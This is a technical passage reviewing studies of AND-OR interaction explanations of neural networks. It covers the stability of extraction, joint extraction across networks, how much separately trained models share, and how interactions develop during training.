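Chen and colleagues measured how far two extractions can differ. They took a trained BERT network and a sentence from a film review, and fitted the γ's twice, with the same words, baseline and loss. Only the starting values differed. They drew each of these from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. From each extraction they kept the 100 strongest AND interactions and the 100 strongest OR interactions, and calculated the overlap separately for each kind. Chen and colleagues report:

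| Network | Overlap of AND interactions | Overlap of OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.90% | 16.18% |
| BERT-large | 17.84% | 20.90% |

The text of the paper gives only the highest of these overlaps, as "only 21% overlap". The lowest, 10.90 per cent for the AND interactions of BERT-base, is barely above chance. Ten words have 1,024 subsets, so a list of 100 contains 9.8 per cent of them, and two such lists drawn at random would share 9.8 per cent of their entries on average. The overlap for the OR interactions of BERT-large is about twice that.

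The comparison with chance is rough, partly because some inputs may have only eight or nine variables. With nine variables, which give 512 subsets, random lists would share 19.5 per cent of their entries, and with eight they would share 39 per cent. Any shorter sentences in the test would raise the chance level, making the measured overlaps look even worse.

Some subsets are also more likely than others to enter a list. The random starting values give sets with many words large random effects, because the effect of a set of eight words adds up 256 of these values. If the lists contained only these starting effects, both would be full of large sets and share a little over a quarter of their members. The measured overlaps are lower, so the optimiser clearly changed the lists a good deal.

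The optimiser that extracts the interactions may not have finished. At order 8, the random start alone produces AND effects with a standard deviation of 16, whereas log-odds of only 3 correspond to a probability of 95 per cent. So nearly all of what the optimiser has to remove at first is noise from the random start.

Chen and colleagues show the five strongest interactions from each of two starts for a sentence about the "drowsy heaviness" of a synchronised swimmer in a wool wetsuit. The two groups differ, and the effects have absolute values between 2.9 and 4.3. On another sentence, many of the 50 strongest effects they print lie between 0.1 and 1. Left-over starting noise would explain the large effects in the swimmer sentence, but so might a difference between the sentences. The losses at the end of each run would be more informative.

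The length of the lists also lowers the overlap. Zhang and colleagues found on average between 10 and 79 salient interactions per input, counting both kinds, while this test compares 200, so the lower part of each list probably consists of small effects whose ranking hardly matters. Comparing only the ten strongest interactions, or weighting the overlap by effect size, would better test whether the main content of an explanation stays the same after a new start. The swimmer sentence suggests that it may not, but that is only one example.

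Most users would never see this variation because, according to Li and Zhang, the usual practice is to start with every γ at zero. Repeated extractions then give the same list, which makes the result reproducible but no less arbitrary. For x1 + x2, starting at zero splits every output in half and yields four interactions with an effect of 0.5, with each variable appearing once in the AND list and once in the OR list. This is already one of the sparsest lists as measured by the loss, although it has twice as many interactions as either of the two simple descriptions. The experiment with random starts therefore exaggerates how much an ordinary user's results would vary, but it correctly shows that the network's outputs and the loss do not determine the list.

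### Why large sets are the least stable

Ties and starting values can change the list of extracted interactions even when the network's outputs are identical. A slight change in the outputs can also change the list, most of all for large sets of words.

Chen and colleagues model the change as a random number added to the output for each masked input, independently of all the others and with a standard deviation of σ. The AND effect of a set S adds and subtracts 2^|S| of these outputs, and the variances of independent numbers add up in either case. The noise in the effect therefore has the same variance as for random outputs,

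2^|S| · σ².

Its standard deviation is σ multiplied by the square root of 2^|S|, and it doubles with every two additional words. The same result holds for OR effects. If σ is 0.5 per cent of the output range (the difference between the outputs for the full and the fully masked input), the noise in an effect is:

| Order of the interaction | Outputs in the sum | Noise, as a share of the output range |
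|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 1% |
| 4 | 16 | 2% |
| 6 | 64 | 4% |
| 8 | 256 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16% |

A deviation too small to notice in a single output can therefore create a salient interaction among eight words. If the largest real effect is about as large as the output range, the usual threshold is 5 per cent of that range, and the noise at order 8 would exceed it more than half of the time. Across all orders, noise alone would push roughly 140 of the 1,024 AND effects above the threshold.

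Real networks don't behave that badly. Qihan Ren, Gao and colleagues counted averages of only 29 to 80 salient AND interactions per sentence in three language models. These models' outputs can't contain independent deviations of half a per cent unless their largest interaction effects were much larger than the output range.

The weak point is the assumption that noise is independent across masked inputs. A trained network adds no random number to its output, so "noise" has to mean something else, such as the change in output caused by a slightly different input or by incidental details of training. These changes will usually be similar for similar masked inputs. If two masked versions of a sentence differ in only one word, whatever slightly raises the score of one will often raise the score of the other.

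Similar changes in the outputs cancel because the formula adds half of the outputs and subtracts the other half. If every output rises by the same amount, no effect of order 1 or higher changes. If the changes for any two masked inputs have correlation ρ, the variance becomes 2^|S| · σ² · (1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.9 reduces the 8 per cent at order 8 to 2.5 per cent. If each word contributes its own small change regardless of which other words are visible, only single-word effects change.

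The deviations can also fail to cancel at all. If they alternate in sign with the number of visible words, they all add up, and at order 8 a deviation of half a per cent becomes 128 per cent. So the formula for independent noise is neither an upper nor a lower limit. How fast noise grows with order depends on how a network's deviations are related across masked inputs, which has to be measured.

Some evidence suggests that large sets are less stable even without this assumption. In *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023) added random disturbances to a network's input and lower layers instead of its output, so the network determined how the disturbance affected each masked input. They proved that high-order interactions are more sensitive to such disturbances than low-order ones. They also found that high-order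 interactions were weaker in Bayesian networks, whose weights are drawn from probability distributions each time the network runs.

In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, researchers progressively deleted parameters from two image networks. Accuracy stayed at about 92 per cent up to a pruning ratio of 14.6 per cent in one network and 59.8 per cent in the other. Over this range, about 82 per cent of the low-order interactions survived but only 30 per cent of the high-order ones, and the lost effects had almost entirely cancelled each other out. The paper interprets the lost interactions as noise-like patterns that the network had contained. But deleting parameters also changes the outputs, and scattered changes in the outputs would disturb the high-order effects most anyway. Overfitting is another possible source of high-order interactions, and the noise formula can't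 be used to distinguish it from noise.

Researchers try to remove such noise by subtracting a small error term δ(T) from each output before splitting it into interactions. They optimise the δ's together with the γ's, again to make the list of interactions as sparse as possible. Chen and colleagues limit each δ to 2 per cent of the output range, and the studies of pruning and SFT use the same kind of term; Li and Zhang had suggested a limit of 5 per cent. Either limit is large enough to remove deviations of half a per cent. However, the procedure can also remove genuine interactions with effects below the limit, because it cannot distinguish a small real effect from a small error.

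The error term leaves the loss convex and doesn't break the ties. With a limit of 2 per cent, the optimiser can shrink the outputs of x1 + x2 slightly, but this lowers the loss of both descriptions by the same amount. When researchers compare a network with its pruned version, an arbitrary choice between tied lists could look like an effect of pruning. The pruning study chooses the splits of both networks together, using a loss that also rewards agreement between them, and gives the sensitivity to γ as its reason.

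## How are interactions shared by several networks extracted?

When two networks yield different lists of interactions, the difference may come only from how the optimiser chose each network's AND-OR split. Chen and colleagues therefore choose the splits for all the networks together, so that the interactions match as closely as the outputs allow. Their method needs a definition of a shared interaction and a loss function that is lower when the networks share more interactions.

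### What counts as shared

Chen and colleagues take several networks trained for the same task and give them the same input, divided into the same variables. Each network has a list of salient AND interactions and a list of salient OR interactions. An interaction is shared if it appears on the same kind of list for every network. The score of one network is then

s = (number of shared interactions) / (number of this network's salient interactions),

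with one score for AND and another for OR. This score is the overlap, which the paper calls "generalization power". In the paper's illustration, two networks read "They said the black dog is over David". Both have an AND interaction between "black" and "dog", while only one has an AND interaction between "they" and "said". Both also have an OR interaction between "black" and "dog", which counts separately.

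Two networks can get different scores from the same comparison. If one has 20 salient interactions, the other has 40, and they share 15, the first scores 75 per cent and the second 37.5 per cent. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues usually keep the same number of strongest interactions from each network. A score for three networks is not comparable with a score for two, because adding a network can shorten the list of shared interactions but not lengthen it.

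Under this definition, the size and sign of a salient effect do not matter. In one film review, the set of all ten chosen words counts as shared, although its absolute effect is 0.24 in BERT-base and 1.38 in BERT-large. A set that raises the score in one network and lowers it in the other would also count. Two later studies of language models are stricter. Zhang and colleagues require the effect to have the same sign in both models, as do Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*.

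The outputs must also refer to the same thing. This is easy for classifiers, where v is the score of one label, but two language models may predict different next words. Zhang and colleagues explain a token that both models rank first. Lou and colleagues choose the token whose ranks in the two models have the lowest sum. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of LLaMA with OPT-1.3B, the main text describes the explained word as the one with the highest probability, but the appendix describes it as the next word of the document, which may be a different word.

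### The joint loss

Separate extraction minimises the sum of one network's absolute effects. For several networks, Chen and colleagues arrange the AND effects in a matrix with one row for each set of variables and one column for each network, and the OR effects in a second matrix. With ten words and two networks, each matrix has 1,024 rows and two columns. They take the largest absolute value in each row and add these up:

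R = the sum, over all sets S, of max |I_and(S)| + max |I_or(S)|,

where each maximum is over the networks. With a single network, R is the ordinary sparsity loss.

Suppose that the AND interaction between "black" and "dog" has an effect of 2 in the first network. The second network can then have any effect between −2 and 2 on this set without increasing R. An effect of 1.5 on a set that the first network doesn't use would increase R by 1.5. Minimising R therefore tends to move effects onto sets that another network already uses, provided that each network's interactions still add up to its own outputs. The signs make no difference here either. (Anyone implementing the method should take the absolute values before the maximum. An appendix to the paper writes the two steps in the opposite order, so that the pair −5 and 0.1 would cost 0.1 instead of 5.)

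R also allows what Chen and colleagues call redundancy. Only the largest effect in each row contributes to R, so the optimiser can use the smaller ones to replace part of a larger effect elsewhere without adding to R.

A constructed example, which is not from their paper, shows how far this can go. The first network outputs 1 whenever word 1 is visible and ignores word 2. The second outputs 1 whenever word 2 is visible and ignores word 1. Each network has a description with one interaction and another with four:

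| Interaction | First network, short | Second network, short | First network, long | Second network, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| word 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| both words (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| either word (OR) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four descriptions are exact. For instance, when only word 1 is visible, the first network's long description gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the second network's gives −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The row maxima add up to 2 for both the short pair and the long pair. But the short descriptions share no interactions, while the long ones share all four, even though the two networks respond to different words.

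Chen and colleagues close the loophole by adding a second term:

joint loss = R + α · (the sum of all absolute effects in all networks),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. In the example, the absolute effects add up to 2 for the short descriptions and 4 for the long ones, so any α above 0 favours the short ones.

A smaller α also makes the loss favour sharing more strongly. One unit of effect adds 1 + α to the loss if it is the largest in its row, but only α if another network has a larger effect there. Using a set that no other network uses therefore adds six times as much to the loss as using one that another network already uses more strongly when α is 0.2, but only twice as much when α is 1.

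The joint loss is convex, like the sparsity loss, because the largest of several absolute values of linear functions is convex. Standard linear programming software could therefore find its exact minimum too. The joint loss breaks some ties between equally sparse lists, because a list that matches another network's now gives a lower loss, but other ties remain. For example, if both networks compute x1 + x2, the joint loss is 2 + 4α whether they both use the two single-word interactions or both use one OR and one AND interaction. A shared interaction can therefore still be an arbitrary choice, made jointly for both networks.

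### Common splits and small errors

Chen and colleagues found the joint loss hard to minimise and added an assumption to help. They expect well-trained networks to have similar AND-OR splits, so they write each γ as a sum of two numbers:

γ(T) for network i = a common part for T + network i's own part for T.

All networks share the common part. The absolute value of each network's own part may not exceed half the average difference between that network's outputs for full and fully masked inputs. If gradient descent pushes it past this limit, the method resets it to the limit.

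This limit is fairly loose. If the average difference is 3 and both networks output 3 on some masked input, each network's own part can be anything from −1.5 to 1.5. This range allows one network's output to go entirely into the AND part and the other's entirely into the OR part, with a common part of 0. As long as no own part reaches its limit, the common part doesn't rule out any combination of splits or change the minimum of the loss. It only helps gradient descent move all the splits together. If the descent stops early, this may make the lists more similar than they would be at the minimum.

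Each network also has its own small error terms, limited to 2 per cent of its output range. Chen and colleagues checked that the interactions still approximated the outputs of both BERT networks well without these terms. They also used the same error terms when extracting interactions from each network separately, so the terms do not favour joint extraction in the comparison.

Joint extraction compares only the sets of words and their effects, so it can be applied to BERT-base and BERT-large even though one represents a token by 768 numbers and the other by 1,024. It took an average of 27 seconds per input for the two image networks, 45 for the two BERT networks and 47 for LLaMA and OPT-1.3B. The images had eight variables and most of the sentences had ten, so each image network had to process only a quarter as many masked inputs per image as a language network did for a ten-variable sentence.

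### What joint extraction found

Chen and colleagues compared joint and separate extraction on 200 film-review sentences, the openings of documents from a reading-comprehension data set, and 100 images of the handwritten digit 3. Joint extraction produced a higher overlap for all three pairs of networks, with the largest improvement for the BERT pair.

They show the interactions in full for one sentence, a review of the film *The Ring* that compares watching it to standing in the Seattle drizzle. The ten variables include "cold", "wet" and "Seattle", and they allow 2,048 AND and OR interactions, of which Chen and colleagues kept the 50 strongest in each network:

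| Extraction | Shared by BERT-base and BERT-large | Found in only one network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 16 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Joint | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

Two random lists of 50 would share about 1.2 interactions on average (50 × 50 / 2,048). Even separate extraction found about 13 times as many shared interactions, and joint extraction added nine more. These counts come from a single sentence, so the exact numbers should not carry much weight.

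The 16 shared interactions are also surprising because they make up 32 per cent of each list, while two extractions from the same BERT network shared at most 21 per cent when the optimiser started from random numbers. The two tests use different sentences and lists of different lengths, and the film review is only one case. Still, the most likely explanation is that both extractions for the film review started from the same values, such as zero. If so, the starting values can affect the overlap more than the difference between BERT-base and BERT-large does.

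Joint extraction makes the lists slightly less sparse. Some loss is unavoidable when both methods reach their minimum, because separate extraction already gives each network the smallest possible sum of absolute effects. On the BERT pair, the joint lists were still sparser than lists that used only AND interactions, and they had a higher overlap. (Chen and colleagues counted each AND-only interaction twice in this comparison, so that every method had 2,048 interactions.)

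Chen and colleagues also tried six values of α from 0 to 1 on the BERT pair. The overlap fell as α rose, while the sparsity hardly changed. They take this as evidence that penalising only the largest effect in each row increases sharing without making the lists much longer. The result also suggests that redundancy was not a serious problem for these networks, because removing the second term did not make the lists much less sparse.

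But the networks, the sentences and the outputs were the same for every value of α, so the whole change in overlap came from the extraction. The score therefore depends on a setting of the loss function as well as on what the networks have in common.

### Does a higher score mean more common knowledge?

According to Chen and colleagues, their interactions "better reflect common knowledge shared by different DNNs" (deep neural networks). Their main evidence, the higher overlap, is partly circular. The joint loss is lower when two lists coincide, and the score then measures how much the same two lists coincide on the same input. The score would probably rise even if the additional agreement came entirely from the choice of splits.

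Two very simple networks, again constructed for illustration, show how this happens. Network A computes x1 + x2, and network B computes x1 OR x2. Separate extraction may describe A by two single-word interactions, while B has a single OR interaction. Joint extraction rewrites A:

| Descriptions | Interactions of A | Interactions of B | R | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | word 1: 1, word 2: 1 | OR: 1 | 3 | none |
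| Joint | OR: 1, AND: 1 | OR: 1 | 2 | OR |

Both descriptions of A are exact and equally sparse. The absolute effects in the two networks add up to 3 in both rows, so the term with α is the same and the joint loss is always lower for the second row. The overlap rises from zero to half of A's interactions and all of B's, although neither network has changed.

A's description also depends on which network it is paired with. Suppose that A is paired with a network that computes x1 alone. Then R is 2 if A has two single-word interactions and 3 if it has an OR and an AND interaction, so joint extraction chooses the single-word interactions. The two pairings therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether A treats the two words separately or as a pair, which is awkward for an explanation of A.

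Chen and colleagues could reasonably reply that joint extraction only chooses among descriptions that are exact, apart from the small error terms. Separate extraction has to choose among them too, and it chooses arbitrarily when several lists are equally sparse. Choosing the list that makes two networks easier to compare is no worse than choosing arbitrarily, and it may well be better. An overlap of zero is also misleading, because A and B have the same output on three of the four masked inputs. The joint description puts their agreement into the OR interaction and their difference into A's AND interaction.

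Joint extraction also produces identical lists for two copies of the same network once it reaches its minimum, as a measure of what two networks share should. If both copies use the same sparsest list, R is the smallest sum of absolute effects that one copy can have. If the effects differed in size anywhere, R would be larger than the sum for at least one copy, and therefore larger than this minimum. Separate extraction from random starts does not give full overlap for two copies of the same network.

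Minimizing the loss also doesn't guarantee that two networks will share interactions. A network that responds only to word 1 and one that responds only to word 2 have no interaction in common at the minimum, as long as α is above 0.

The reply works best when two descriptions are equally sparse. Joint extraction may also accept a less sparse description of one network because it matches the other. With α at 0.2, one unit of effect on a set that only this network uses adds 1.2 to the loss, as much as six units on sets where the other network has larger effects. The optimiser can therefore lower the loss by replacing one interaction with several weaker ones on those shared sets, even if their absolute effects add up to almost six times as much. The sparsity of the lists fell only slightly in the experiments, so such replacements were probably limited, but an average over many interactions can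 hide some of them.

A third network would help to settle how much of the additional sharing is genuine. Researchers could extract interactions jointly from the first two networks and separately from the third. They would then count how many of the first network's 50 strongest interactions also appear among the third's, once using the interactions from joint extraction and once using those extracted from the first network alone. If joint extraction finds patterns that networks trained for the task generally share, its interactions should match the third network's better. If it mainly fits the first network to the second, the match should improve little or not at all. Chen and colleagues extract interactions from two networks at a time and measure sharing between the same two.

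Shuffling the second network's outputs among masked inputs with the same number of visible words, then repeating the joint extraction, could also show how much agreement the loss produces when there is no real agreement. The shuffle keeps the average output at each level of masking but destroys the connection with particular words. The number of interactions still shared would be a much better baseline than the 1.2 expected from random lists.

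Lou and colleagues avoid the circularity more simply, by extracting each language model's interactions separately with the ordinary sparsity loss and comparing the lists afterwards. The joint loss therefore can't have produced the agreement they find, though their method may miss some agreement that ties hide.

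## How much do separately trained networks share?

Published estimates of how much two networks share range from about a third of their salient interactions to nearly all of them. This is partly because the studies measured different things. They differed in whether they extracted the interactions jointly or separately, whether they counted interactions or added up their effects, and which networks they paired, from two networks with the same architecture to language models from different companies.

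### Small classifiers

Li and Zhang compared pairs of small networks trained on tables, images and 3D objects. Some pairs had the same architecture but different starting weights, and others had different architectures. Li and Zhang report an overlap of 0.5 to 0.95 between the interactions of paired networks. A joint loss could not have produced this overlap, because they extracted each network's interactions separately.

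The upper end of that range comes from uneven thresholds. Li and Zhang kept the second network's threshold at 5 per cent of its largest effect but raised the first network's from 5 to 30 per cent, which left only its strongest interactions. So an overlap of 0.95 means that nearly all of the strongest interactions in one network are also salient in the other. With equal thresholds, the overlap can be as low as a half.

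Their random baseline of less than 0.05 is also too low, because they drew the random sets from all possible sets, while salient interactions tend to have few variables. With nine variables, two random lists of 25 AND interactions share about 5 per cent of their entries, but they share 19 per cent if both lists contain only sets of up to three variables. An overlap of half is still well above that.

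Chen and colleagues compared four pairs of networks in 2024. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 both learned to tell the handwritten digit 3 from other digits with 100 per cent accuracy. BERT-base and BERT-large classified film reviews with accuracies of 91.3 and 93.3 per cent. The other two pairs, LLaMA with OPT-1.3B and LLaMA with Aquila-7B, were language models that the team used without further training.

Low-order interactions were more likely to be shared than high-order ones in the digit, film-review and LLaMA–OPT comparisons. Chen and colleagues also found high similarity between the two digit networks, despite their different architectures. But this is a fairly easy test, because the digit images had eight variables and so only 256 possible AND interactions. Long lists of interactions therefore overlap a good deal by chance, and lists of all 256 overlap completely.

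The interactions in LLaMA and Aquila-7B were much more similar to each other than those in the two BERT networks. Chen and colleagues suggest that large language models are better at removing wrongly learned interactions. But the networks differed in task as well as size, since the BERT networks classified film reviews and the larger models predicted the next word. Comparing small and large models from one family on the same sentences would show more clearly whether size matters.

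### Newer language models

In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported on two more pairs: Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They found that both pairs shared a high proportion of effects, and that the proportion was highest for interactions of one or two words. They drew no strong conclusions about orders 8 to 10, where there were very few interactions.

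Zhang and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' method for extracting shared interactions. That method extracts interactions from both models jointly, so some of the agreement may come from the joint loss. Zhang and colleagues' choice of prompts also favours agreement, because both models gave the highest probability to the token being explained. Two models probably share fewer interactions on prompts they would continue differently.

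It is hard to say how independent these models are. DeepSeek made its two distilled models by training existing Llama and Qwen models on text generated by its larger model, R1. Zhang and colleagues avoided the most obvious dependence by pairing the Qwen model with the Llama-based distillation rather than the Qwen-based one. But the models in each pair may still have learned from much of the same public text. If two models share an interaction between the words of a famous quotation, they may both have memorised the quotation.

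*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* notes that it is usually infeasible to determine which data the developers of large models used. The study compares LLaMA-3.1-8B with LLaMA-7B, an older model from the same company, and repeats the pairing of Qwen2.5-7B with the Llama-based distillation. It again finds that shared interactions are mostly of low order. Comparing Qwen2.5-14B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B would be a useful control. If these related models shared no more than Phi-4 and the distilled model do, common ancestry would be unlikely to explain the sharing.

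### Training a second network on other data

Two networks trained on the same data can learn the same accidental patterns, so the interactions they share may not be true of the task. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN*, proposed avoiding this problem by training a second network, the baseline, on the test samples. An interaction in the network under study counts as generalisable if it is also salient in the baseline, with the same sign.

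An earlier definition required an interaction to occur often in the test set and to push consistently towards one category. Checking this for language would mean searching many test sentences for the same group of words. With a baseline network, researchers only need to run both networks on the same input and compare their interactions.

The shortcut assumes that the baseline has learned the interactions that the test data support. If the baseline misses a real pattern, the target's interaction wrongly counts as not generalisable. An interaction can also wrongly count as generalisable. If motorbikes usually stand on asphalt in both sets of pictures, both networks may learn to use the asphalt, although it has little to do with motorbikes.

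Zhang and colleagues applied this design to VGG-16. They split the training set of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, into two equal halves with no pictures in common. The target learned from one half and the baseline, with the same architecture, from the other. They then measured how much of the target's salient effect came from interactions that the baseline shared:

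| Part of the target's effect | Generalisable |
|---|---|
| Order 1 | over 70% |
| Order 6 | 32.75% |
| All positive effects | 42.7% |
| All negative effects | 31.6% |

More than half of the positive effect and more than two thirds of the negative effect came from interactions that the baseline did not share. The high figure for single variables (order 1) applies to only part of the total. If it holds for positive effects, single variables can make up at most 61 per cent of them, because a larger proportion would raise the overall figure above 42.7 per cent.

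The unshared interactions may matter less to the network's score than these percentages suggest, because positive and negative effects partly cancel. Suppose an image has positive effects of 5 and negative effects of −2, for a total of 3. At the average proportions, the shared interactions contribute 0.427 × 5 − 0.316 × 2, which is about 1.5, or half the score. With effects of 10 and −7, the total is still 3, but the shared interactions contribute about 2.1. The rest of the score still depends on interactions that only the target has.

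The decline from order 1 to order 6 is hard to interpret, partly because fewer interactions would coincide by chance at order 6. Ten variables give only ten possible AND interactions of order 1. If seven of them are salient in each network, 70 per cent will coincide by chance, before any check of their signs. There are 210 possible AND interactions of order 6, and two random lists of 20 would share less than 10 per cent. The 32.75 per cent at order 6 may therefore be more surprising than the 70 per cent at order 1. High-order effects are also more sensitive to small differences between outputs, so they would probably coincide less often even if both networks had learned nearly the same thing.

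The experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from the data, because the two networks were trained on different pictures and also in separate runs. A third VGG-16, trained on the same half of the pictures as the target but with new starting weights, would separate the two causes. If it also shared only about 43 per cent of the positive effect, a new training run would be enough to explain the difference, whereas a share of 80 per cent would mean that most of the difference came from the pictures.

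The pruning study keeps the name "generalizable" but does not train networks on separate data, because retraining large models is impractical. Instead, it uses independently trained networks as references. It compares ResNet-56 and VGG-19 with each other, both trained on the training set of CIFAR-10, another collection of small photographs. It also compares larger ResNets with a vision transformer, and vision transformers with a ResNet, all trained on ImageNet-1k. An interaction that passes this test has survived a change of architecture, which is a harder condition than being shared by two VGG-16 networks, but the test does not show whether it would also survive a change of training data.

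Such different architectures are also hard to compare because the study masks them at different depths. It masks blocks of internal activations after two stages of layers in the larger ResNets, but after the first layer in the vision transformers. After two stages, a ResNet has mixed information from neighbouring patches, so replacing one block leaves traces of that patch in the blocks around it. The vision transformer loses the patch more completely. This difference could lower the overlap even if both networks use the picture in similar ways.

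### What the percentages count

The main figures are not directly comparable:

| Networks | Extraction | Measured by | Same sign required | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifiers | separate | number | no | 50–95% |
| BERT-base and BERT-large, one film review | separate | number | no | 32% |
| BERT-base and BERT-large, same review | joint | number | no | 50% |
| VGG-16 on two halves of Tiny-ImageNet | joint | strength | yes | 42.7% of positive effect, 31.6% of negative effect |

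Measuring sharing by strength rather than by number gives more weight to salient interactions with large effects. If a network has one shared interaction with an effect of 3 and nine unshared ones with effects of 0.2, it shares 10 per cent by number and 62.5 per cent by strength. Li and Zhang found that strong interactions are shared more often, so the VGG-16 figures would probably be lower if Zhang and colleagues had counted interactions instead of weighting them by strength.

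Chen and colleagues ignored signs when deciding which interactions two networks share, even though they added up positive and negative effects separately for each order. If a pair of words has an effect of 2 in one network and −2 in the other, it counts toward the shared positive effect of the first and the shared negative effect of the second. It would be odd to call this common knowledge, since the same pair has opposite effects in the two networks.

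The pruning study requires the same sign and changes the joint loss accordingly. Its loss includes the sum of all absolute effects and a second part, which adds the largest positive effect and the size of the largest negative effect for each set. Effects of 2 and 1.5 on the same set add 2 to this second part, while effects of 2 and −1.5 add 3.5. Placing effects with opposite signs on the same set therefore doesn't reduce this part of the loss. This improves on Chen and colleagues' loss.

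Even the stricter measures treat sharing as all or nothing. If the threshold is 0.1, an interaction with an effect of 2 in the target and 0.11 in the baseline adds its full 2 to the shared effect. One with effects of 0.11 and 0.09 counts as unshared, although the two networks nearly agree. Counting the smaller of the two effects as shared whenever the signs match would avoid both problems, giving 0.11 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

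Apart from Li and Zhang's classifiers, these studies also cover only 14 different pairs of networks, and they always compare two networks at a time. That makes it hard to say what all good networks have in common. If the target shares 42.7 per cent of its positive effect with each of two other networks, the part it shares with both could be anywhere from zero to 42.7 per cent.

Quanshi Zhang co-authored all the studies behind these figures. Searches by topic found no replication from outside his group, though a search through the papers that cite this work might find one. An independent test would be especially useful because the results depend on many choices, such as the baseline value and the loss.

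### Is there one "ultimate" set of interactions?

Chen and colleagues conclude from the similarity of the two digit networks that well-trained networks probably converge to "a set of ultimate interactions for a task". Zhang and colleagues write that language models with state-of-the-art performance also tend to rely on similar interactions.

The conjecture has some support. The overlap between networks is usually well above what random lists would give, even without joint extraction, and the strongest interactions are the most likely to be shared. This overlap was not guaranteed, because two networks could agree on every whole picture and still respond quite differently when parts of it are missing. A classifier's accuracy depends on its output for the whole input, which is one of the 1,024 outputs that determine the interactions among ten variables.

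For the same reason, a task need not have one ultimate set of interactions. Suppose that every positive review contains two particular words and no negative review contains either. A network that responds only to the first word and one that responds only to the second would both be perfectly accurate, but they would share no interactions. Real data contain many such redundancies. For example, a network can recognise a motorbike from its wheels or its handlebars, and the task doesn't determine which it uses. Training may favour one solution, but then the interactions that networks share partly reflect how people train them.

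The VGG-16 experiment is the most serious evidence against the strong form of the conjecture. The two networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same kind of pictures, and the extraction method favoured agreement. Even so, most of the target's effect came from interactions that the baseline lacked. The results better fit the weaker claim that networks trained for the same task share a core of strong, mostly simple interactions, and that each also has many of its own.

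Defenders of the strong form could reply that these networks were not well trained. Each was trained on only half of the pictures, and Zhang and colleagues link the later part of VGG-16's training to overfitting. The objection is fair if "well trained" is defined without reference to sharing. Otherwise any disagreement between two networks would mean only that at least one was not well trained, and no result could count against the conjecture.

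To test whether there is one ultimate set of interactions, researchers could train many pairs of networks on separate datasets of increasing size and measure their accuracy on a third dataset. If there is one such set, the unshared part of the interactions' effect should shrink towards zero as accuracy improves. If it levels off well above zero, even among the most accurate networks, the task allows several good solutions.

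## Where do the interactions that networks do not share come from?

Interactions found in only one network tend to be more complex than shared ones. Lou and colleagues compared pairs of language models on financial texts and Wikipedia passages, and the interactions found in only one model usually involved more words. They also outnumbered the shared interactions, but their positive and negative effects largely cancelled, so the score of the predicted word came mainly from the shared interactions. These results are averages, and on some prompts most of the effect came from interactions found in only one model.

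Lou and colleagues suggest that the unshared interactions behave like noise. But part of the cancellation between their positive and negative effects comes from how many there are. If effects are equally large and have random signs, ten of them leave on average 25 per cent of their total strength after cancelling, and a hundred leave 8 per cent. Better evidence comes from when these interactions appear during training.

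### One network during training

An untrained network already has interactions, because its random weights produce a number for every masked input. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked networks for images, film reviews and 3D objects from initialization to overfitting, when a network keeps improving on its training examples but no longer on new ones. At several points, they summed the absolute effects of all salient interactions of each order.

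Before training, most of the strength lay in the middle orders and little at either end, a shape Ren and colleagues call a spindle. The number of possible sets at each order is enough to explain this shape. Ten variables form 10 sets of one, 252 sets of five and one set of ten. If random weights give every set an effect of about the same size, order five has 25 times the total strength of order one. If the noise in each effect also grows with order, as it does when the outputs contain independent noise, the peak moves to order six.

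In the first phase of training, middle-order and high-order interactions shrank almost to nothing while low-order interactions grew. In the second phase, the networks acquired interactions of higher and higher order. This phase began at about the time the gap between training error and test error started to widen, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

He and colleagues divide the later part of training into a middle and a last phase. In the middle phase, the new interactions are more complex and generalise less well, and the test error still falls, but more slowly. In the last phase, few of the new interactions are simple, the gap between training and test error widens, and the test error may rise.

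In the middle phase, the network is still getting better on new inputs while it acquires late, complex interactions, so these should not all be dismissed as useless. He and colleagues also describe the non-generalisable interactions as the direct cause of the gap between training and test error. Their evidence is that the two increase together. But interactions are a way of rewriting the outputs, and the error is calculated from the outputs, so some connection of this kind is unavoidable. It would be more convincing to prevent a network from acquiring these interactions and see whether the gap stays small.

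### What the 2024 proof assumes

Ren and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of the two phases, in which linear regression stands in for training the network. The regression targets are the finished network's outputs on all masked versions of one input. They model the network at an earlier stage as the best fit to those targets when noise disturbs the signal that switches each interaction on or off. For an interaction of order k, this noise has variance 2^k · σ², where σ² shrinks during training.

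The idea is easiest to see with a single interaction. (This is a simplification of their problem, which has 2^n interactions at once.) Suppose that the finished network has one AND interaction, with order k and effect w*. All k variables are visible in one out of every 2^k masked inputs, so an estimate w has an average squared error of (w* − w)² / 2^k. The noise adds 2^k · σ² · w². The sum of the two is smallest at

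w = w* / (1 + 4^k · σ²).

High orders are at a disadvantage twice over, because the interaction is active less often and its signal is noisier. The share of the final effect that the network has at two noise levels is:

| Order | Much noise (σ² = 0.01) | Little noise (σ² = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 100% |
| 4 | 28% | 98% |
| 6 | 2% | 71% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 13% |

As the noise declines, low-order interactions appear first and high-order ones follow. For the full problem, Ren and colleagues derive an exact formula for the best fit and check numerically that the advantage of low orders over high ones shrinks as the noise falls. When no noise is left, the network has exactly its final interactions.

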